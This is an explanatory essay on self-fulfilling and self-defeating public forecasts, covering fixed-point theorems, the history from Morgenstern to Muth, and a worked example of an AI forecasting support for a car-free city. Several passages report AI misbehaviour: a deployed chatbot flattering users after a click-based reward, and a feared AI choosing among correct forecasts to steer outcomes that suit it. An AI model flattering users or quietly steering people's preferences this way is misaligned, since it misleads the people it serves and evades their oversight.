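# Choosing among self-consistent forecasts when an AI predicts preferences that its predictions change

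## What happens when a forecast changes the preferences it describes

A public forecast about people can change what they do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives two examples. Predictions of inflation affect how consumers behave and so affect inflation, and predictions of crime affect where police forces send officers and so affect crime. Social scientists have debated whether such forecasts can be right since at least 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publication can turn a true forecast into a false one. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that a correct public forecast can still exist, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes this history and connects it to *performative prediction*, the name machine-learning researchers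 have used since 2020 for prediction that changes the data it predicts.

A forecast of preferences is a special case because it may change what people want, and with it the standard by which they would later judge whether the forecast did them any good. A forecast of next year's inflation may also change what it predicts, but people will go on disliking high prices much as before.

### Where AI systems already predict preferences

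Many chatbots get part of their manner from a model that predicts people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Hudson cites as a case of predicting human preferences, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that people's preferences drift during and after the labelling, so the scores describe preferences that have since changed.

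OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from a deployed model. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company thinks several changes together caused this behaviour, and that the click data probably made it worse because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

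Recommender systems also predict preferences. X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, and according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), a model ranks posts by using a user's past behaviour to predict what that user will like and what will lead to a block. There is good evidence that such a feed can change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted political opinion in a conservative direction. The effects on attitudes persisted, although Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on partisanship. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found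 no political effects.

In both of these cases, the system's prediction affects people through the answer it writes or the post it puts at the top, and no one reads the forecast itself. Survey forecasting comes closer to publishing a forecast. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans’ Distributional Responses*, prompt a language model directly for the distribution of answers to a policy question. The polling company Gallup has built AI agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel and is testing how well they predict answers to new questions. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using the agents for Gallup's published population estimates.

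The caution looks justified, since Smith and colleagues (2026) found in a Pew Research Center study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and do especially badly for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Forecasting *changes* in values is an even newer field. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) use language models to predict how demographic groups' answers change between waves of the World Values Survey. *ProgressGym* (2024), a benchmark built on historical text, has separate tasks for predicting moral change and for the feedback between human and AI values. These problems can't be separated once a forecast is public, because the forecast can then change the values it predicts.

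### A car-free centre, in numbers

Suppose an AI publishes a single number p, the share of a city's residents who will prefer a car-free centre in five years, and every resident reads it. Residents are influenced by what they expect others to want, some because a car-free centre works better when shops and bus routes adapt to it, and others because they like to agree with their neighbours. Suppose also that the AI forecasts far better than any system just described and knows exactly how the city will respond.

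The published number is the *announcement*. The *reaction function* g gives, for each announcement p, the share g(p) that follows once p is public:

- g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, for p up to 0.4
- g(p) = 2p − 0.5, for p from 0.4 to 0.6
- g(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, for p above 0.6

One resident in ten will want the cars gone even if the announced forecast is zero per cent, and one in ten will want them to stay even if it is 100 per cent. The rest are influenced by the forecast. When the forecast is low or high, raising it by ten percentage points persuades another five per cent of residents to want the cars gone. Around 50 per cent, the same increase persuades another twenty per cent, because many residents will want the cars gone only if a majority does.

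If the AI publishes nothing, the share in five years will be 0.30. This is the *baseline*. Publishing the baseline, as an honest forecaster naturally would, makes it wrong, because people respond to the forecast and the share becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25.

Residents who hear no forecast behave as though they expected 40 per cent support, since g(0.4) is 0.30. Support drops because the news that it is only 30 per cent discourages some of them. Publishing the corrected figure of 0.25 would not help, because support would then fall to 0.225. Heitzig (2026) makes the general point in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a forecast computed on the assumption that nobody will hear it describes the wrong situation, because anyone who asks for a forecast intends to read it.

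An announcement is correct once published only if g(p) = p. Such an announcement is called a *fixed point*. Solving this equation for each of the three pieces of g gives three fixed points: 0.1 + 0.5p = p gives p = 0.2, 2p − 0.5 = p gives p = 0.5, and 0.4 + 0.5p = p gives p = 0.8. Each solution lies in the range where its formula applies. These are the city's only correct announcements, because each piece is a straight line with a slope other than one and so can meet the line g(p) = p only once.

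| Announcement | Share five years later | Error of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | – |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 too high |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 too high |

The middle forecast, 0.5, is less stable than the other two because a small error in the announcement produces a larger error in the result.

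A *self-fulfilling forecast* moves the outcome from its baseline towards the announced figure, and a *self-defeating forecast* moves it away. An announcement of 0.9 is self-fulfilling because it raises support from 0.30 to 0.85, although it is still wrong by five points. An announcement of 0.30 is mildly self-defeating because it moves support away from 0.30. Some writers, including Heitzig, use "self-fulfilling" only for forecasts that come exactly true, which are the fixed points.

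Hudson gives a harsher example, an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 90 per cent triggers the extra care and so is wrong by 70 points.

### Changed choices and changed preferences

An announcement of 0.8 could affect two residents in different ways. The first has always wanted a car-free centre but never signed a petition for one because she thought the cause hopeless. Now she signs, because she has learned something about her neighbours, but she still ranks the two versions of the centre as she always did. The second resident used to enjoy driving into town. Over five years in which everyone around him expects the centre to become car-free, he stops enjoying it and comes to want the cars gone, so his preference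 has changed. A person's preference has changed if they would rank the outcomes differently even with the same beliefs and options.

A third resident is harder to classify. She would like a car-free centre if most people wanted one, because busy streets are pleasant and deserted ones are not. Otherwise she would rather keep the cars. The announcement reverses her answer to a survey but not her ranking of the full situations (car-free and busy, car-free and deserted, open to cars). The second and third residents both contribute to the movement in g, but the first does not, because she was counted as a supporter from the start. From here on, movement in g means a real change in what people want, like the second resident's, except where the text notes otherwise.

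Economists have often set this distinction aside. In the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, choosing one option over another indicates a preference for it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts revealed preferences with stated ones, which researchers obtain by asking people. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Lambert lists this objection among the weaknesses of the utility theory that RLHF relies on.

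*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes a further notion, *considered* preferences, which are the choices people would make if they had adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many social media users object to the heated tone of debate there but still engage with posts that provoke outrage. A system that learns only from their clicks will get their considered preferences wrong.

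The distinction between changing behaviour and changing preferences becomes less clear over time, because each influences the other. Within five years, a resident of the city who starts taking the bus because she expects parking to disappear may come to prefer the bus. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), designers of commercial recommenders aim to steer behaviour (clicks, purchases, time on the platform), but this can start a feedback loop that changes the preferences behind it.

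If the announcement changed only how residents act, one could still ask which outcome better serves the preferences they already had. But if it changes their preferences, the standard for judging the outcome depends on which forecast was announced. Banning cars from the city centre would please four in five residents after an announcement of 0.8, and keeping cars there would please four in five after an announcement of 0.2.

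### Which number to announce, and whether picking one is manipulation

Accuracy cannot determine which of the three numbers the AI should announce, because each will prove exactly right if announced. Yet in a city of a million people, 600,000 more residents will want a car-free centre after an announcement of 0.8 than after one of 0.2. Announcing nothing is also a choice, since it leads to a share of 0.30 when the AI or its operator could have brought about a different one.

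Heitzig describes the same predicament with a founder who asks an *oracle*, an AI restricted to answering questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. In his model, an answer of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate once given, while the chance of success with no information is 0.4. He argues that whichever of the three the oracle reports, it makes a decision about the founder's world on grounds that her question didn't supply. The decision is weightier in the city's case because the residents have no settled wish about the centre of their city, whereas the founder wants her startup to succeed whatever the oracle reports.

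The other question is whether picking one of the numbers manipulates the city. Arguably it does. Residents asked for a forecast and received a decision, and checking the forecast against the facts later would not reveal this, since the facts will agree with whichever fixed point the AI chose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to care even when every published word is true, because it treats AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as partly a matter of governing how those systems influence the preferences people form.

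But influence alone is a poor sign of manipulation. Perdomo sees it as a benefit that predictions can change outcomes, since people forecast disease in order to prevent it, and Heitzig likewise thinks that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn. Heitzig worries instead about the AI's discretion. If several answers would come true, the AI's rule for picking among them affects what happens, and a capable system could learn to use that rule to bring about outcomes that suit it. On that view, an announcement of 0.8 might be innocent or manipulative depending on how the AI arrived at it, though the residents would read the same number in either case.

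## Whether a correct public forecast exists

The imaginary city has three correct announcements, but some populations react in ways that make every possible announcement wrong. Between 1928 and 1980, economists and philosophers worked out much of what determines whether a correct announcement exists, mostly using prices and elections as examples.

### Prophecies that fail and prophecies that succeed

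Morgenstern's 1928 thesis made several arguments against economic forecasting. *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a blog post about the thesis, reports that he thought economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and that he contradicted himself. Better data might answer the objection about samples, but his argument about publishing forecasts would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data. If producers believe a forecast of high prices, they produce more and prices fall. If the forecaster foresees this and publishes a lower figure, producers react to that figure instead, and so on without end.

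Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But if Moriarty works that out, Holmes should go to Dover. If Holmes hears of Moriarty's prediction, he will do the opposite, whatever it is.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) described forecasts that bring about what they predict. Such a forecast starts as a false description of a situation and changes people's behaviour in ways that make it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank is insolvent. He thought this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

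Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers were unemployed after the First World War, and employers facing strikes were among the few who would hire them. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, since strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. He also noticed that a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to expose, because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of being right.

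Merton discussed the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people heard it, only in a footnote. The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for both cases, and for any other influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, after the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Popper's term as a new name for Merton's idea, although Popper's term is broader. For a time Popper thought the effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later gave up that view.

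Merton's bank example shows that publishing a forecast does not always make it wrong. But his depositors make the rumour true by acting on it, whereas Morgenstern's producers act against the forecast. In 1948 it was still unclear whether any public forecast could be right about people like those producers.

### A price forecast that stays correct

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that a correct public forecast could exist. They distinguished a *private* prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a *public* one, which people read and may act on. They then asked when a public prediction can come true even though it changes events.

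Their model describes the market for a single commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast P. The market price is therefore a function of the forecast, p = R(P), and a public forecast is correct when R(P) = P. R has the same role here as g in the city.

Suppose the price of a sack of wheat after the harvest is 12 − 0.5E, where E is the price farmers expected when they planted. The higher the price they expect, the more they plant and the lower the price turns out to be. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of 10, so the price will be 7. If a forecaster publishes 7, farmers plant less and the price rises to 8.5. Morgenstern was right that the obvious forecast defeats itself, but a forecast of 8 is correct because it leads to a price of 12 − 4 = 8.

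The right figure depends on how far farmers believe the forecast. Suppose they only move halfway from last year's price towards the published one.

| Published price | Price if farmers believe it fully | Price if farmers move halfway towards it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 7.00 | 8.50 | 7.75 |
| 7.60 | 8.20 | 7.60 |
| 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.50 |

The correct forecast is now 7.60 instead of 8. Farmers who half believe it expect a price of 8.80, but the actual price is 7.60, as forecast.

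A correct public forecast may exist without anyone ever learning what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know every equation in it, including the one that describes how much suppliers believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty in predicting social events is the ordinary one of making a correct private prediction. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension of the model by Rothschild, in which the price settles over successive harvests if the public forecast is perfect but never does if the forecast is even slightly off.

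A public forecast can be correct even in financial markets, which look like the hardest case for the 1954 argument, if it already allows for the trading it causes. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues that if a public forecast implied a reliable profit, traders would keep buying until the price had moved and the profit was gone. This rules out only public forecasts that traders can exploit, and a forecast that allows for their trading leaves them nothing to gain.

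### Simon's election poll

Simon learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, as Perdomo notes, and studied it in election polls. Some voters may favour the candidate leading in the poll (the *bandwagon* effect), and others may favour the one trailing (the *underdog* effect). A polling company that simply reports what people told its interviewers will be wrong in either case.

Suppose 56 per cent of voters would choose candidate A if there were no poll, or if the published poll showed a tie. Let P be A's published share and V her share of the vote. In an electorate with a bandwagon effect, each point above 50 in the poll might win her an extra half a point:

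V = 0.56 + 0.5(P − 0.5)

Publishing 56 per cent would then give A 59 per cent of the vote. The correct forecast is 62 per cent. In an electorate with an underdog effect of the same size, each point above 50 costs her half a point:

V = 0.56 − 0.5(P − 0.5)

Publishing 56 per cent would now give her 53 per cent, and the correct forecast is 54 per cent. So two polling companies with identical interviews should publish figures eight points apart if their electorates react in these different ways.

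A correct poll can also change who wins if the bandwagon effect is strong, but not if voters favour the underdog. With underdog voters, any forecast that gave A 50 per cent or less would leave her with at least 56 per cent of the vote and so would be wrong, however strongly voters reacted. But if there were a bandwagon effect and each point in the poll moved the vote by two points instead of half a point, a forecast of 44 per cent for A would come true, and she would lose an election that she would have won without the poll. The only correct forecast in which she won would be 100 per cent, because her share can rise no further. The city reacts like a bandwagon electorate, because a higher forecast always raises support for the car-free centre.

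### The proof

Both papers rely on the reaction function being *continuous*, meaning its graph has no jumps. A small enough change in the announcement changes the outcome as little as one likes.

The proof for a single share between 0 and 1 starts with d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the announcement.

1. At p = 0, d(0) = g(0). This is at least zero, because a share cannot be negative.
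2. At p = 1, d(1) = g(1) − 1. This is at most zero, because a share cannot exceed one.
3. If d is zero at either end, the announcement at that end is correct.
4. Otherwise, d is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since g is continuous, so is d, and a continuous function cannot get from a positive value to a negative one without being zero somewhere in between (the intermediate value theorem).
5. Where d(p) = 0, g(p) = p, so that announcement is correct.

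In the city, d(0) = 0.1 and d(1) = −0.1, so there had to be at least one correct announcement.

Simon's version of the argument was a drawing, which Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner reproduce in *Performative Prediction* (2023), their survey of that field. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A point on the left edge marks the outcome after a forecast of 0, and a point on the right edge marks the outcome after a forecast of 1. Wherever these points are, an unbroken line between them must touch the square's diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

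This argument no longer works when the forecast contains several numbers. Suppose the AI announces that a share p of residents will support a car-free centre and a share q will want more trams. Correcting either figure may make the other wrong. If actual support becomes q for the car-free centre and 1 − p for trams, the reaction is g(p, q) = (q, 1 − p). Announcing (0.6, 0.5) leads to (0.5, 0.4). Announcing that leads to (0.4, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.6), then (0.6, 0.5) again. The forecast (0.5, 0.5) would be correct, but announcing each new result in turn never reaches it.

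Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from the early twentieth century, covers such cases. It applies when the set of possible forecasts is bounded, includes its own edges and is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If a continuous reaction function turns every forecast in the set into an outcome in the same set, at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces. Lists of separate shares between 0 and 1 form a set that meets these conditions, as do forecasts of how a population will divide among several options. The theorem does not give the number of correct forecasts, and Perdomo notes that the 1954 papers also left open how to find one efficiently.

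### What the proof assumes

The proof can fail if outcomes are unbounded. If sellers always ask for one euro more than the published price, then R(P) = P + 1 and every forecast is one euro too low. Forecasts of the share of people who will prefer something avoid this problem because a share is always between 0 and 1.

The shape of the set of possible forecasts also matters. Suppose a forecast announces the time of day when a road will be busiest, and drivers always postpone their journeys so that the peak comes an hour later than announced. Every forecast is then an hour too early. The reaction is continuous and times of day are bounded, but they form a circle, which is not convex.

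Continuity is the most questionable assumption. Suppose Moriarty announces the probability p that Holmes will go to Dover. Holmes goes to Dover if the figure is below one half and gets off early otherwise:

- g(p) = 1, for p below 0.5
- g(p) = 0, for p from 0.5 up

No announcement is correct. If p is below 0.5, the outcome is 1, and if p is 0.5 or more, the outcome is 0, so the outcome never equals p. In Simon's drawing, the line jumps from above the diagonal to below it at p = 0.5.

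Hudson's intensive care example has the same problem. Patients get extra care only if their forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. Their actual risk is 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it, so no forecast is correct once the staff have read it.

A crowd may react smoothly even if each of its members has a sharp threshold. Palacio-Vera discusses drivers who choose between two routes and want to avoid the one that most others take. If every driver takes route A when the forecast puts fewer than half the traffic there, and route B otherwise, the crowd behaves like Holmes. But suppose some drivers like route A more than others do, so that the drivers' thresholds are spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent. Each driver still switches abruptly, but the share on route A falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero as the forecast rises from 40 to 60 per cent. A forecast of 50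 per cent then puts half the drivers on each route and is correct.

A forecaster must know the reaction function to use the theorem, although the theorem holds even if nobody knows it. Palacio-Vera drops the assumption that the forecaster knows it, in a model with two kinds of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, any forecast comes true, even if the forecaster doesn't know what would have happened without it. If people believe it less than fully, not every forecast comes true. In one of his examples, the forecaster publishes 7/8 while knowing that the result will be half that, so the public forecast is false but the forecaster's private prediction of 7/16 is right.

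Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct public forecast is impossible in such a case. But if the result is always half of the published forecast, zero is the one correct forecast, so the example does not contradict the 1954 theorem. It does show that the theorem may offer little in practice, because the only correct forecast might be one that nobody wants to publish.

### Can mathematics settle the matter?

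In the 1980s the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was not entitled to use continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers and a vote share can only move in steps. The physicist John Barrow took a similar view in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education (*Taking it to the limits*, 1998), replied that Simon only meant to show that publishing polls does not logically conflict with their being accurate. Barrow answered in a letter that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems like choices. He also appealed to arguments by Popper and Donald MacKay that predictions of this kind are impossible.

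Barrow is right about the theorem, but how much it matters in practice depends on the size of the jumps. Suppose no jump in g is larger than δ. Somewhere between 0 and 1, the outcome goes from above the announcement to below it. If it jumps there, the outcomes on either side are at most δ apart, so one of them lies within about δ/2 of the announcement. In an electorate of 1,000 people who change their votes one at a time, δ is a tenth of a percentage point. Some forecast will then be accurate to about a twentieth of a point, which is far more accurate than any poll.

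*Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, offers another way around the problem, in which a person chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the forecaster's announcement. If that dependence is continuous, a correct announcement exists even though the person must choose one option or the other. Suppose that when Moriarty announces a probability p that Holmes will go to Dover, Holmes goes there with probability 1 − p instead of switching abruptly at a threshold. Moriarty can then correctly announce one half, although this won't help him decide where to wait. The essay grants that the result depends entirely on continuity, so every forecast still fails if Holmes keeps his sharp threshold.

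The continuity objection is strongest when many people switch at once. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 argument has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics. It also reports that some authors, citing work by Henshel in 1995, think the argument rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unlike social life. That claim seems too strong for large and varied populations, where people's thresholds are likely to differ. It is more plausible where an institution imposes a single cut-off, as the intensive care unit does, or where a forecast decides whether a proposal goes ahead.

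Aubert also objected that mathematics cannot establish facts, including facts about what is possible. He added that Simon's proof was redundant because everyone already knew that published election forecasts had sometimes come true. In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling*, Aubert (1984) complained more broadly about the prestige of mathematics, saying that there is no better way to silence an academic colleague than to cite a deep theorem.

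Morgenstern had claimed that forecasts must fail in principle, and a single consistent model in which one succeeds is enough to refute that. Aubert is right that no theorem could show that real voters react continuously, but the refutation doesn't require them to. Past successes would also refute Morgenstern's claim, but they wouldn't explain when to expect another. Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). By then the 1954 papers had helped to inspire the theory of rational expectations, which studies economies where people's beliefs turn out to be correct.

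### Solving the equation without chasing it

In the 1960s, philosophers discussed the subject as *reflexive prediction*, a prediction whose spread helps make it true or false. In one of their examples, an economist predicts a glut of a crop, growers switch their land to other uses, and the glut never comes.

In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck considered a forecaster who repeatedly publishes a figure, sees how people would react, and corrects it. He argued that a correct forecast is possible if these corrections converge, because the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this a tempting mistake and said Buck had misunderstood their theorem. Their forecaster solves R(P) = P beforehand and publishes once, rather than publishing a series of false forecasts that gradually improve.

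Whether repeated corrections converge does not show whether a correct public forecast exists. Let g(p) be the result when a forecast of p is announced, so that a forecast is correct if g(p) = p. If g(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct. Now suppose that g(p) = p/2 for every p above zero, but g(0) = 1. Starting from 0.8, the corrections go to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, converging to zero. But announcing zero produces a result of 1, and no other forecast is correct either.

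Morgenstern was right that each correction to a public forecast can provoke a new reaction, but wrong to infer that no forecast can remain correct once published. Finding one that does is difficult, because the forecaster must know how people would react to forecasts that nobody has ever published.

### When the forecaster's data react too

Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster publishes one number for one situation. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, used a general model of exchange under uncertainty to study forecasts based on data. He found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

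An invented market, much simpler than Jordan's model, shows how more data can hurt. Shares in a farming company are worth 10 after a good harvest and 6 after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The forecaster sees the share price but not the harvest, and publishes an estimate of what the shares are worth. Most buyers offer exactly that estimate. Other buyers, who know the harvest and have their own reasons for buying, raise the price by 1 after a good harvest and by 5 after a bad one.

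Suppose the price reveals the harvest. The forecaster then publishes 10 after a good harvest and 6 after a bad one, so the price is either 10 + 1 = 11 or 6 + 5 = 11. Since these are the same, the price reveals nothing. Suppose instead that the price reveals nothing, so the forecaster always publishes 8. The price is then 8 + 1 = 9 after a good harvest and 8 + 5 = 13 after a bad one, which reveals the harvest and makes 8 the wrong estimate. So no rule for turning the price into a forecast is consistent, although a forecaster who ignored the price and always published 8 would be right on average.

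The trouble is that the forecast jumps instead of changing smoothly with the data, because the forecaster can infer everything from the slightest difference between the two prices but nothing when they are equal. Central banks may face a related problem if they respond to inflation forecasts. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford studied in 1997 whether professional inflation forecasts can be both informative and consistent with the policy that responds to them. An AI that forecast preferences from social media posts would face a similar problem, because the people it described would read its forecasts and post about them.

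### When no announcement is correct

Errors can persist even when a correct announcement exists. With g(p) = 1 − p, for example, the corrections can swing back and forth for ever. To test for a correct announcement, the forecaster can take one announcement that proved too low and a higher one that proved too high, and then try values between them. If the reaction is continuous, repeatedly halving the gap will shrink the errors towards zero. If it jumps instead, the errors stay large however close together the announcements get, as in the intensive care unit, where a forecast of 70 per cent is 20 points too low and one of 71 per cent is 51 points too high.

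A hospital could run this test on many similar patients. A city that makes one forecast every five years could not, and would have to rely on a model of its residents or on surveys of how they would react. In practice, a very steep reaction is as bad as a jump. If drivers' thresholds all lay between 50.4 and 50.6 per cent, the correct forecast would be just under 50.5 per cent. But a forecaster who published only whole percentages would send everyone down route A by forecasting 50 and down route B by forecasting 51.

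If no announcement is correct, the forecaster can publish the one with the smallest error. Against Holmes, that announcement is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5. Perdomo shows that forecasts drawn at random can be right on average, even when the reaction to them has jumps. Moriarty could toss a coin between announcing 0.5 and announcing a figure just below it. Holmes would then go to Dover half the time, which matches the average announcement, but each announcement would be wrong by about 0.5.

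The forecast with the smallest error can also be the wrong one to choose. In the intensive care unit example, the most accurate forecast is exactly 70 per cent. It misses by only 20 points, but it leaves the patient without extra care and with a 90 per cent risk of death. A forecast of 90 per cent misses by far more but gets the patient the extra care. An AI that optimised only for accuracy would choose the 70 per cent forecast.

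The hospital can do better by asking for two forecasts, 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Both remain true after the staff have read them, because each is conditional on a decision that the staff still have to make. This works less well for preferences. In the city, the forecast itself changes what residents want, without a separate decision in between. An AI could publish the whole reaction function, but residents would read that too and might respond in ways it did not describe.

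The forecaster can also avoid a false claim by publishing nothing. A forecast kept in a sealed envelope can still be correct because nobody reacts to it. But this works only if people learn nothing from the silence. Suppose the hospital's AI withheld its forecast only for patients whose risk it could not state correctly. Staff would soon notice that a missing forecast marked the patients who benefit most from extra care, and would start giving them that care. The risk would fall to 20 per cent, just as if the AI had published a forecast of 90, so the sealed forecast would have to be 20 per cent to be correct.

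## When several forecasts would be correct

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one correct announcement if the reaction is continuous, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the city's three. The steepness of the reaction function at each one shows which would survive a small mistake. Economists have met the same problem in markets, where more than one set of expectations can come true, and they have several theories about which one people will settle on.

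### Which correct forecasts would last

Suppose the AI publishes a forecast, waits for the result, and publishes that result as its next forecast, while the city's reaction function stays the same.

| Round | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.49 | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.2125 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
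| 5 | 0.206 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.775 |
| Eventually | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Near 0.2 and 0.8, the reaction function has a slope of 0.5, so each round halves the error. These are *stable* fixed points. At 0.5 the slope is 2, so each round doubles the error until the forecast leaves the steep stretch. In general, a fixed point is stable if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and unstable if the slope is below −1 or above 1.

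Instability matters less to a forecaster who publishes once than to one who publishes repeatedly. A single announcement of 0.51 leads to a share of 0.52, and an error of one percentage point is small by polling standards.

Every starting point below 0.5 leads to 0.2, and every starting point above it leads to 0.8. These two ranges are the *basins of attraction* of the stable forecasts. The baseline of 0.30 is in the lower basin, so if residents expected each result to match the last one, support would drift down towards 0.2 even if the AI made no forecast. The startup described by Heitzig has the same structure, with an unstable forecast of 0.8 between stable ones at 0.1 and 0.9.

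The slope also limits how many forecasts can be correct. If it is below one everywhere, there is only one correct forecast, because once support is below the forecast, raising the forecast further widens the gap. There can be several only if, over some range, raising the forecast by ten points raises support by more than ten. In the city, this happens between 40 and 60 per cent.

### Forecasts that overshoot

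A forecast behaves differently when raising it lowers the outcome. In the wheat market of the previous section, the price was 12 − 0.5E, where E is the price farmers expect, and the correct forecast was 8. If the forecaster starts at 7, farmers believe each forecast, and each resulting price becomes the next forecast, the forecasts are 7, 8.5, 7.75, 8.125 and so on, alternately too low and too high. They settle on 8 because the slope of −0.5 halves the error each time.

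If farmers respond more strongly, so that the price is 20 − 1.5E, the correct forecast is still 8. But starting from 7, the successive prices are 9.5, 5.75 and 11.375, each further from 8. At a slope of exactly −1, the swings stay the same size.

A forecaster can stop the swings by publishing the average of the first guess and all the results so far. In the second market, the forecasts are then 7, 8.25, 8.04 and 8.02, and they soon settle. Averaging would not bring forecasts back to 0.5 in the city, because a forecast slightly above 0.5 leads to a result that is higher still, which raises the average.

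If forecasts are self-defeating, the outcome falls as the forecast rises, so the two can be equal only once. When the outcome also changes continuously with the forecast, there is exactly one correct forecast. A forecaster therefore has to choose between correct forecasts only when forecasts encourage what they predict.

Agricultural economists once used swings of this kind, which they called the cobweb, to explain the regular rise and fall of pig prices. Muth (1961) doubted this explanation in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. The observed cycles were longer than the cobweb predicts, and random shocks alone can produce fairly regular cycles. The cobweb also assumes that farmers never learn, because it has them expecting high prices in the years when the theory predicts low ones.

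### Correct expectations without a forecaster

Muth proposed instead that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations *rational*. In his simplest market, with prices measured as deviations from their equilibrium level, the average price that follows an expected price e is −(γ/β)e, where γ measures how strongly supply responds to the expected price and β measures how strongly demand responds to the actual price. Expectations are rational if e = −(γ/β)e, which is the earlier condition g(p) = p with an expectation in place of an announcement. With ordinary supply and demand, the only solution is e = 0, so firms expect the equilibrium price.

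Muth's main argument was that if economists could predict prices much better than firms do, they could profit by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts, and that this opportunity would disappear once firms' expectations improved. He concluded that a public prediction of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani studied would have no substantial effect unless it used inside information.

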